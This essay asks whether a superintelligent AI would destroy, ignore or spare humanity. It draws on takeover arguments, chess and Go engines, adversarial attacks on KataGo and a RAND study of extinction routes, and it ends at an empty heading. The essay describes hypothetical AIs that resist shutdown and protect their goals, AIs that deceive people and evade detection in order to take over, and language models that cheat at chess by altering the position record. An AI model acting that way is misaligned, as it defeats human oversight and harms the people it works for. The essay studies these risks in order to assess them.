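# Would a superintelligent AI destroy humanity, ignore it or spare it? The argument that the AI always wins

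## The question and the steps of the argument

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best humans and human organisations at nearly every task that needs thought. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for about two decades over what would happen to people if someone built one. Some expect it to take control of the world and kill everyone in the process. Others think it might ignore people or find some reason to keep them alive. The pessimists usually imagine a contest in which humans and the AI want incompatible things, the more intelligent side wins, and the losing side dies.

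The best-known statement of the whole argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews it and goes through its reasoning in some detail. Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
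2. It will have goals of its own, and pursuing them will take resources.
3. Humans will be in its way, or will be made of matter that it can use.
4. It will win the contest that follows.
5. So humanity is destroyed.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to build a superintelligent AI because companies openly plan to and no physical law keeps silicon minds below biological ones. They base their claim about its goals on how engineers make these systems. An optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers until a language model does well at its training tasks, and nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want, in the same sense that a chess program wants to win when it defends its queen and exploits mistakes, whether or not it feels anything. They expect training to produce goals that the makers did not intend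 and would not endorse, much as evolution favoured humans who reproduced and ended up with humans who crave ice cream. An AI with such goals is usually called misaligned. They compare humanity in a conflict with a superintelligent AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, attributes much the same chain of reasoning to 12 speakers in the debate. In the study's reconstruction, the chain ends with an AI that competes against, overrides or displaces humanity, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". Displacing humanity would be a win of some kind for the AI, but it would not necessarily involve killing anyone. There are therefore three questions to settle: whether the AI could win, whether it would want to, and whether winning requires human deaths.

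### What counts as winning

In chess everybody knows what a win is. In a contest with a superintelligence, "winning" could mean that the AI

- reaches its own goal,
- becomes safe from interference, so that nobody can switch it off or change its goal,
- controls the world, or
- kills everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their confidence in terms of the AI's own goal. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they observe that a human player cannot predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can easily predict that it will win. They argue that a smart enough AI will likewise reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. That may well be right, but it does not establish what the destination is.

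Most writers use "takeover" to mean control of the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes it as humanity's loss of control over its own future, a disenfranchisement of all humans. People can be disenfranchised without being killed, so extinction, the death of every human, is only one possible result of a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly analyses extinction separately from the collapse of civilisation.

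An AI can achieve its goal completely without even inconveniencing anyone. Suppose its only final goal, meaning the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to compute the first trillion decimal digits of pi. It could run in a data centre for a while, print the last digit and then want nothing more.

Now suppose the goal is as many digits as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an agent of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He warns that it would cooperate with people only while that served its goal, and would change its behaviour at once if it expected more digits from destroying the human species. Let D₁ be the number of digits the AI expects if it kills everyone, and D₂ the number it expects if it does not. It kills everyone if D₁ is greater than D₂, which depends on such things as how much it would lose in a war and how much useful matter lies elsewhere. The modest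 version of the goal does not guarantee our survival either. Bostrom remarks that an agent with a finished task might go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had finished, as long as it sacrificed nothing it cared about.

### Two theses about goals

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could have a pointless goal. His orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A mind could have superhuman skill at these things and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A natural objection is that such an intelligent mind would understand moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, and even if fully understanding them does move one to act, a system could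 be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to fully understand them.

This thesis is about what is possible. It removes one reason for feeling safe, the hope that benevolence comes with intelligence, but it doesn't predict which goals real AIs will have, because those depend on how people build them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks that training on human examples might bring an AI's values quite close to human ones. An image model trained on a great many photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace suspects that the fear of an AI with one crucial value missing dates from when people expected to write the values down by hand. She allows for a worse outcome, in which training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values and whose actual values could be any distance from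 human ones.

The other thesis is about means. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. His example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard being turned off is a terrible outcome, and it will try to prevent it. It also has reason to protect its goal from alteration and to improve its own software. It will want space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. The robot doesn't need to feel fear or greed to do any of this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, while adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

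Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, which they want only because these help with something else. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He claims only that these help with "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that the presence of rival superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understands. Researchers have since tried to turn the claim into theorems, with mixed results.

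Taken together, the two theses mean that the argument does not require the AI to be malicious. Yudkowsky made this point in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that it could simply have another use for your atoms. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats this line. Such an AI is indifferent in the sense that its final goals give no weight to human lives, for or against.

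The argument is strongest when applied to a maximiser, an agent that always prefers the option with the highest expected value. Such an agent has some use for practically everything. Grace doubts that useful AIs must be like that. She imagines systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and make business forecasts, but they do not invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers did not give them that pattern of behaviour. She grants that some pressures push such systems toward maximising. The abstract argument does not settle how strong those pressures are or how much maximising it takes to produce a disaster, which are empirical questions.

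### Necessarily, by default or probably

People who accept the conclusion hold stronger or weaker versions of it. Some say a superintelligence would *necessarily* destroy humanity. One conceivable harmless superintelligence, such as the AI that stops at a trillion digits, is enough to refute that claim. Others say it would destroy humanity *by default*, meaning unless somebody takes specific steps to prevent it. Against that version, the harmless example gives no reassurance until somebody knows how to build such an AI and does. Others say it would *probably* destroy humanity, in which case the dispute is about how likely that is.

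The leading proponents do not claim that a superintelligent AI would necessarily destroy humanity. Omohundro, as quoted by Bostrom, defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom is more cautious still, writing that we "cannot blithely assume" that a pi-calculating superintelligence would leave human interests alone, which is a much weaker claim than that it would kill us. Grace, setting out the standard case before she attacks it, qualifies its steps with "likely" and "probably". The conclusion in her version is that the future will very likely be bad, though a bad future could still have people in it.

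Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This is a claim about what happens by default, though their book's title sounds like a claim of necessity. They hold it with enormous confidence because they think the problem is far beyond humanity's current knowledge and skill. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying from AI. Kraus finds this premature, and so would Rose Hadshar. She concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk, and equally hard to be extremely confident that it poses none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats her conclusion.

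Some restatements of the argument also omit hedges such as "likely" and "many situations". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that machines with a wrong objective "will acquire any and all resources" that help to achieve it.

Yudkowsky warned against this kind of slippage in his 2008 chapter, calling it the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that it would want to bake one. He applied the point to his own side too, arguing that without an argument about its motives, an AI's ability to wipe out humanity is no reason to expect that it will.

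### What could happen to the losers

Suppose there is a takeover, so that an AI or a group of AIs has lasting control over what happens to humanity. People might then meet any of these fates:

- The AI kills them on purpose, because they could switch it off or otherwise threaten its goals.
- It kills them as a side effect, by using up what they need to live.
- It confines them to some part of the world and takes the rest.
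- It keeps them, because it values them or gets something from having them around.
- It trades with them, because a bargain costs it less than a fight.
- It leaves them alone, and perhaps leaves the planet.

An AI has most reason to kill humans deliberately early on, while they can still do damage. Bostrom notes that people "might constitute potential threats" but "certainly constitute physical resources", and the threat matters less the more thoroughly the AI has won. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider a "wildlife refuge" in which humans survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI and flourish within limits. They point out that humans there can no longer threaten the AI, and that the only drawback of their survival is that they use resources the AI could have used better. Whether that is enough to doom them depends on how hard the AI maximises.

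Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less optimistic in a reply to critics, where they ask why an AI that had reduced humans to bare subsistence to gain resources would stop there. The question is fair for an AI whose only motive is resources, but not for one that has a reason to keep people.

Being left alone by one AI looks like the happiest outcome, but it would not protect anybody from the next. An AI interested only in obscure mathematics, or in space, might go away. Cappelen and colleagues observe that the AI companies would then have nothing to sell and would go back to work on a system that stayed.

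### Where the argument can fail

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They sort the ways the conclusion could be false into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build such systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AIs exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy us. In the oversight story, some powerful AIs have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

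In both plateau scenarios, nobody builds a superintelligent AI. Under alignment, the AI would not want to destroy humanity, and under oversight, it would fail if it tried. Alignment here requires only that the AI have no overall reason to destroy people, a condition that Cappelen and colleagues call "AI indifference". The AI does not have to be good or even fond of people. The term "indifference" can mislead, because the AI in Yudkowsky's remark is also indifferent but kills everyone.

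They think none of the four stories is easy to bring about. A ban has to hold against every party that would gain by breaking it. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up. Competition over resources and control makes alignment difficult, and so do the purposes for which companies build AI. A firm wants artificial workers that advance its interests against those of other firms, so their design puts them in conflict with some humans.

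One of their critics, Rory Svarc, objects that conflict does not entail destruction, since states often have clashing goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable power. Their reply weakens the analogy with states, but it does not show that an AI with nothing to fear would bother to kill.

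They also calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed. This happens only if all four stories fail, so they multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have. The table gives the results for five imaginary forecasters. The last column, a further calculation from the same figures, leaves out the two plateaus. It therefore gives the chance of destruction once extremely powerful AI exists, which is the case that matters for a contest between humans and a superintelligence.

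| Forecaster in Cappelen and colleagues | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed, given powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
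| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The inputs are illustrations, not measurements. The moderate optimist's estimate of the risk is low in large part because the AI may never arrive. If it does arrive, the estimate rises from 6 percent to 25. The method also tends to overestimate the risk, because it counts only the escapes on the list. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed this out and proposed another escape, a world of many superintelligences in which aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that as a fifth story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt that it overshoots by much.

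Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as "destroyed" if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose so much autonomy that they can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count it as destroyed if AIs merely hold political control. A refuge whose inhabitants had no real say over their lives would therefore count as destruction even if everyone in it were alive. The table's figures include the chance of outcomes like this, so the chance of literal extinction is lower by that amount.

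## Does the stronger player always win at chess and Go?

The claim that a superintelligence would win a contest with humanity is usually supported by an analogy with chess. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that Stockfish's win is easier to predict than its moves. Yudkowsky (2008) made the same point much earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and for either of them he would guess that the next move is whatever looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better means that he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

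In another of his examples, which has no opponent, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. Before you get in, you can predict that the car will end up at the airport, even though you can't predict any of its turns. To make this prediction, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the streets and plans well enough to get you there.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. As a program becomes better than you at some task, you grow more sure of the result and less sure of its exact actions. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, you could make those moves yourself and play just as well.

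Arbital illustrates this oddity with a second, imaginary program. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities. You would then forecast the same next move for both programs, but a different game. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it has found something good that you missed. When RandomBlue makes one, it is probably a blunder. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains how this is possible. The rules of chess determine what follows from every position, but neither a person nor Stockfish can keep track of it all. A better player knows more of it than you do, so a surprising move from that player is evidence about how the game will go.

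This seems right to me, but only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky is confident that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is aiming at and thinks him "powerful enough to get there". If Kasparov had only his king, he wouldn't be powerful enough, however brilliant he is. Arbital allows another exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play and nobody can do better. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence would draw with a careful ten-year-old. Chess is far more complex, so the useful question is how much of a head start the weaker side needs.

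### The arithmetic of a mismatch

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which carry the name of their inventor, the physicist Arpad Elo. The ratings of two players give each one's expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated R₁ against a player rated R₂,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400)).

Equally rated players each expect half a point per game. A rating lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one in favor of the stronger player, and every further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

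The blogger titotal's 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives his own rating as about 1100 and that of the program Stockfish 14 as 3549. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,449 points gives him an expected score per game of about 1 in 10^(2,449/400), or 1 in 1.3 million. A draw counts as half a point, so this could mean one draw in roughly 660,000 games and no wins.

Nobody has played that many games, and the formula is crude for such large gaps in rating. Titotal thinks his real chance of winning is even lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

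### An extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal reports it, Miles thought there was no point in going into the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". This prompted titotal to calculate how many pieces a superior opponent would have to give up for him to win.

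He started with queen odds, meaning that Stockfish began the game without its queen. He played ten games and lost one. He tried to avoid gross blunders and traded pieces at every chance. By the usual count a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so he began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides have traded all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18. His lead has grown from 30 percent to 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

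When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, he won about half the games. When it gave up a rook, he lost about twenty games in a row before drawing one, and he needed about thirty more to win one, a success rate of about 2 percent. A rook sits in the corner and does little until late in the game, so he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms for about the first twenty moves. When it gave up only a knight, he lost every game.

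The samples are small, but the effect is very large. By the formula, a player who scores 50 percent against an opponent rated 3549 is playing like someone rated 3549. The two bishops were therefore worth about 2,450 rating points to titotal, and the queen about 2,800.

Extra pieces help weak players less than strong ones. Titotal quotes the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a decent club player, and 50 or so to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose the advantage by mistake. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen.

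His answer to Miles is that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome. He does not claim to know how large it would be in a real conflict. Secrecy, new technology and betrayal would help the cleverer side, but a rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while it still depended on humans for electricity. Readers objected that catching it early is itself a contest of intelligence, since a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to reveal itself while it was weak. They also cited strategy games in which human players beat the computer even though the hard settings give it many extra resources.

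### Engines that practise playing a piece down

Stockfish played these games as if titotal were another Stockfish. He noticed this, and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by setting traps that a player like him would fall into. Within two years, some engines were setting such traps.

They come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. In late 2023, volunteers put a version on Lichess, a free chess site, that played without one of its knights. *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) says that it chose its moves as if it were a 3300 player facing a 2800 one. A network that followed a year later had practised on knight-odds games against an engine imitating strong humans. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*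 (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that this network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The best earlier result for an engine giving a knight to grandmasters at that speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

*Man and machine*, McShane's May 2025 chess column in *The Spectator*, reported that the knight-odds engine had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14 points to 2. Nakamura had three minutes for each game plus two seconds for each move. He won the first game but later lost ten in a row. His 12.5 percent was still a good score by the standards of the time. Other players from the world's top fifty had scored 4 percent in 80 games, without a single win, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* by Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers.

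A few weeks later Nakamura played again with an extra rook and lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he also moved first in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help more. Nakamura did draw a match of even faster games when the engine played without a queen.

Fast games favour a computer, so a better test took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The humans had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the engine played 31 games starting without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It played at blitz speed against as many as a dozen people at once. It scored 22 points out of 31, which the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 155 points above the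 opponents' average of 2166, so it performed at about 2321, the level of a respectable master. Many of the opponents were teenagers or younger and probably stronger than their official ratings, which would make the engine's true level a little higher.

The engine has begun to win with larger handicaps too. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over thirty consecutive blitz games in which it started without its queen and the human without one knight. More than a dozen titled players tried. After 300 games the engine had scored over 86 percent against the strong players, and Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, finished ahead, winning 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says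 nobody else came close.

Titotal's extra queen would therefore help much less against the newer engines. According to an estimate from Leela Chess Zero, a human with an extra queen needs to be close to international master strength just to break even against them in blitz. Titotal's games were slower than blitz, but a player rated 1100 is far below that level.

### Why a model of human error is worth a rook

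An engine like Leela looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies. It concentrates its search on moves that look good for whichever side is to play. As the search goes on, it focuses mostly on the opponent's best reply, so it ends up planning for an opponent who finds that reply. This is sensible from an equal position, but it helps little when the engine is a queen down, because every move then loses against perfect replies.

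An engine playing without one of its pieces can partly make up for the loss by provoking errors. Suppose it can choose between two moves. A solid move gives it a 10 percent chance of winning. The other move sets a trap. The engine's chance falls to 1 percent if the human finds the right reply and rises to 60 percent if the human plays the natural but wrong one. An engine that expects perfect replies values the trap at 1 percent and plays the solid move. If it expects this human to go wrong three times in ten, the trap is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60, or 18.7 percent, so it sets the trap.

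*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) builds this into a chess engine's search. The engine searches its own moves as usual. It searches the opponent's moves as usual until it has visited a position a set number of times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies there, and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is eight visits, and five went to one reply and three to another, the simulated opponent will play the first reply with probability 5/8 for the rest of the search, even if that reply turns out to be a terrible mistake. The engine can therefore search for longer without assuming that its opponent knows what the extra search finds.

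Joshi tested both kinds of search against the same fixed opponent, with the engine playing without its queen:

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search did worse with 20,000 positions than with 800 because it found too many good replies for the opponent. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that the Leela volunteers had already run into this problem and capped the search because of it. Joshi puts the gain from the new method at about 150 rating points against humans online.

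The training works on the same principle. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman), a discussion among the developers, one of them says he had a network play more than 400,000 games a piece down against a network that plays like a human. The two never swap colours, so the engine learns to play one side of odds games and to expect human play from the other.

Leela also learns to avoid exchanges, the reverse of titotal's method. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He thinks this holds against any opponent, so the engine's success does not come entirely from human weakness. But some of its moves are bad. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares them to tactics in rock-paper-scissors. A player who throws each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock.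 Always throwing paper beats that opponent but loses to one who throws scissors. Similarly, Leela sometimes retreats a knight to avoid a trade, which an opponent of its own strength would probably punish.

More thinking time helps the human avoid the mistakes that the engine needs to win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that a grandmaster named Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six at knight odds. Liang lost six of the ten blitz games and none of the other four. Benjamin, another grandmaster, then narrowly won a match of eight classical games played over three days, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

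When the human had an extra rook, the engine performed at about 2909 in blitz against members of the world's top fifty, compared with 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. By this rough measure, slow play helped the humans by about 600 points, slightly more than the 500 or so that the Leela Chess Zero project estimates it normally adds. Even with ninety minutes, people had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 percent. An international master rated about 2400 should now break even in a slow game with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 should do so with an extra knight.

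With unlimited time, a human would presumably play well enough to win every game with the extra rook. Even a much cleverer player can't win from a lost position unless the opponent makes a mistake. I think this is a fair reply to Miles, but it is less reassuring than titotal's games, because people needed a much bigger head start once engines had learned what mistakes people make.

### A weak player's trick at Go

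Even a dominant program can misjudge some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions called fortresses, in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that such a game is a draw, while Stockfish may evaluate it as a certain win. McShane gives an example from April 2025, when Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as winning but drew after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match. Fortresses are rare, and an engine that misjudges them can still beat every human player.

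The stronger player can lose when someone deliberately looks for its blind spot. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. By 2022, KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was far better than the best humans. That year Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how they did it. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. The adversary's only task was to beat this one opponent.

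It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule against premature passing stopped it. The researchers then trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent until a move or so before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. In a smaller set of 50 games, it still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment.

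The same adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, and KataGo beats those amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle, because they give each player one number and the player with the higher number is always the favourite. Here "the stronger player" has no clear meaning except the player who beats most opponents.

People can also learn the ring attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of their games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

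KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary was winning again, in 47 percent of games, with a variation on the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much practice as before. A newly trained attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games. According to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, the attacker won only 27 percent when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. The second defence trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The defender learned to stop the attackers it had met, but a new one, trained with less than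 5 percent as much computing power, beat it 81 percent of the time. That attacker nearly always lost when the defender searched more deeply. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the ring attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, where a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

The defences forced attackers to use more resources, and defending against any one known attack took few, but each defence remained vulnerable to new attacks. In the latest published test of this kind, an attacker won 56 percent of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. It is unknown whether KataGo's present networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

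The attack on KataGo offers some hope for a contest with a superintelligence, because it shows that a player can be superhuman on average and still have a simple, fatal weakness. But the attackers practised against a copy of KataGo that stayed the same, and they could lose to it as often as they liked. People facing a superintelligence might get no practice, and it could change its play after the first surprise. An AI could also look for human blind spots the way the attack found KataGo's. The odds engines were built by a similar method, in which a program practised against one kind of opponent until it learned that opponent's mistakes, and one of Leela's developers has proposed borrowing the search that beat KataGo.

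### What a game builds in

Chess and Go fix several things that would be uncertain in a conflict between humans and an AI. The rules are set, so neither player can bring in reinforcements or a third party, or switch the opponent off. Both players also know that a game has begun. Outside the game, neither side is bound by these limits, and some language models have already cheated at chess by altering the record of the position. It is hard to say in general which side this favours. Humans start with control of the power supply, but an AI may be better at finding moves that nobody thought to forbid.

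In chess and Go, the players' aims are also strictly opposed. The two scores in a chess game always add up to one point, so anything that raises one player's expected score lowers the other's by the same amount. Mathematicians call such games zero-sum. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. A buyer and a seller can both gain from a sale, and two countries can both lose a war. If an AI wants something that people could give it without losing much, or if fighting would destroy things it needs, the contest is not zero-sum, and the AI's greater skill at getting what it wants need not be bad for humans.

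Yudkowsky's examples differ in whether the two people's goals are compatible. Kasparov's skill hurts Mr. G because only one of them can win, while the driver's skill helps the passenger because both want to reach the airport. In both cases, we can predict equally well that the skilful planner will reach its goal, but we can't infer from this what will happen to anyone else.

Finally, the aim of chess is checkmate, so a player can win only by defeating the opponent. Defeating people isn't part of the goal of the AI that wants only a trillion digits of pi, though it may have to stop them from turning it off. Even a chess engine takes pieces only when that helps it to win, and it often leaves half of them on the board at the end of the game.

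## The RAND study of how an AI could kill everyone

Killing every human, unlike winning at chess, would require physical means. In May 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, looked into what those means might be. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

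The RAND team started from a sceptical hypothesis, which Vermeer, a physical scientist, described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. It held that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet". One good counterexample would refute this, so the team looked for one. They counted only the death of every human, a stricter standard than in much of the debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can also include the collapse of civilisation.

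Extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Reducing eight billion people to four thousand would mean killing all but one in every two million.

### Bombs, germs and gases

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three ways AI might lead to nuclear war that the researchers considered. A government might give AI a part in its launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might take control of the weapons itself. Any of these could be a catastrophe, but Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everybody or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires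 would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

The researchers could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was likely to cause extinction, and they could not rule it out. They thought it was probably possible to create one that killed nearly everyone it reached, but reaching everyone would be difficult. Communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to find them and kill them separately while the people who normally keep its computers running were dying too.

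The third scenario was deliberate overheating of the planet. If an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people could still live somewhere, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds of years or more, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat and a potential counterexample to their hypothesis. Someone would have to make the gases on the scale of a major world industry, though, and hide the purpose from international monitors. The researchers also said they did not see clearly what an AI would contribute.

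An attacker who combined several methods would not need any one of them to be so thorough. The survivors of a collapse would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, which might kill them all without another attack.

In every scenario, the team concluded, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction,
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants,
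- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough, and
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer argues that an AI missing any of the four would fail. He calls each scenario "immensely challenging" and says that none could happen by accident. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Even so, he opposes shutting AI development down, because people would give up benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict heat-trapping chemicals and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help even if the danger came from humans.

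The team set out to show that no such scenario exists, but the results were mixed. They dismissed one scenario, left one open and accepted one as a physical possibility. They also looked only at weapons that people already know about, and a superintelligence might find others. But some of the obstacles they describe, such as having to reach people on remote islands, have little to do with how clever the attacker is.

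### Killing in order to win, or winning first

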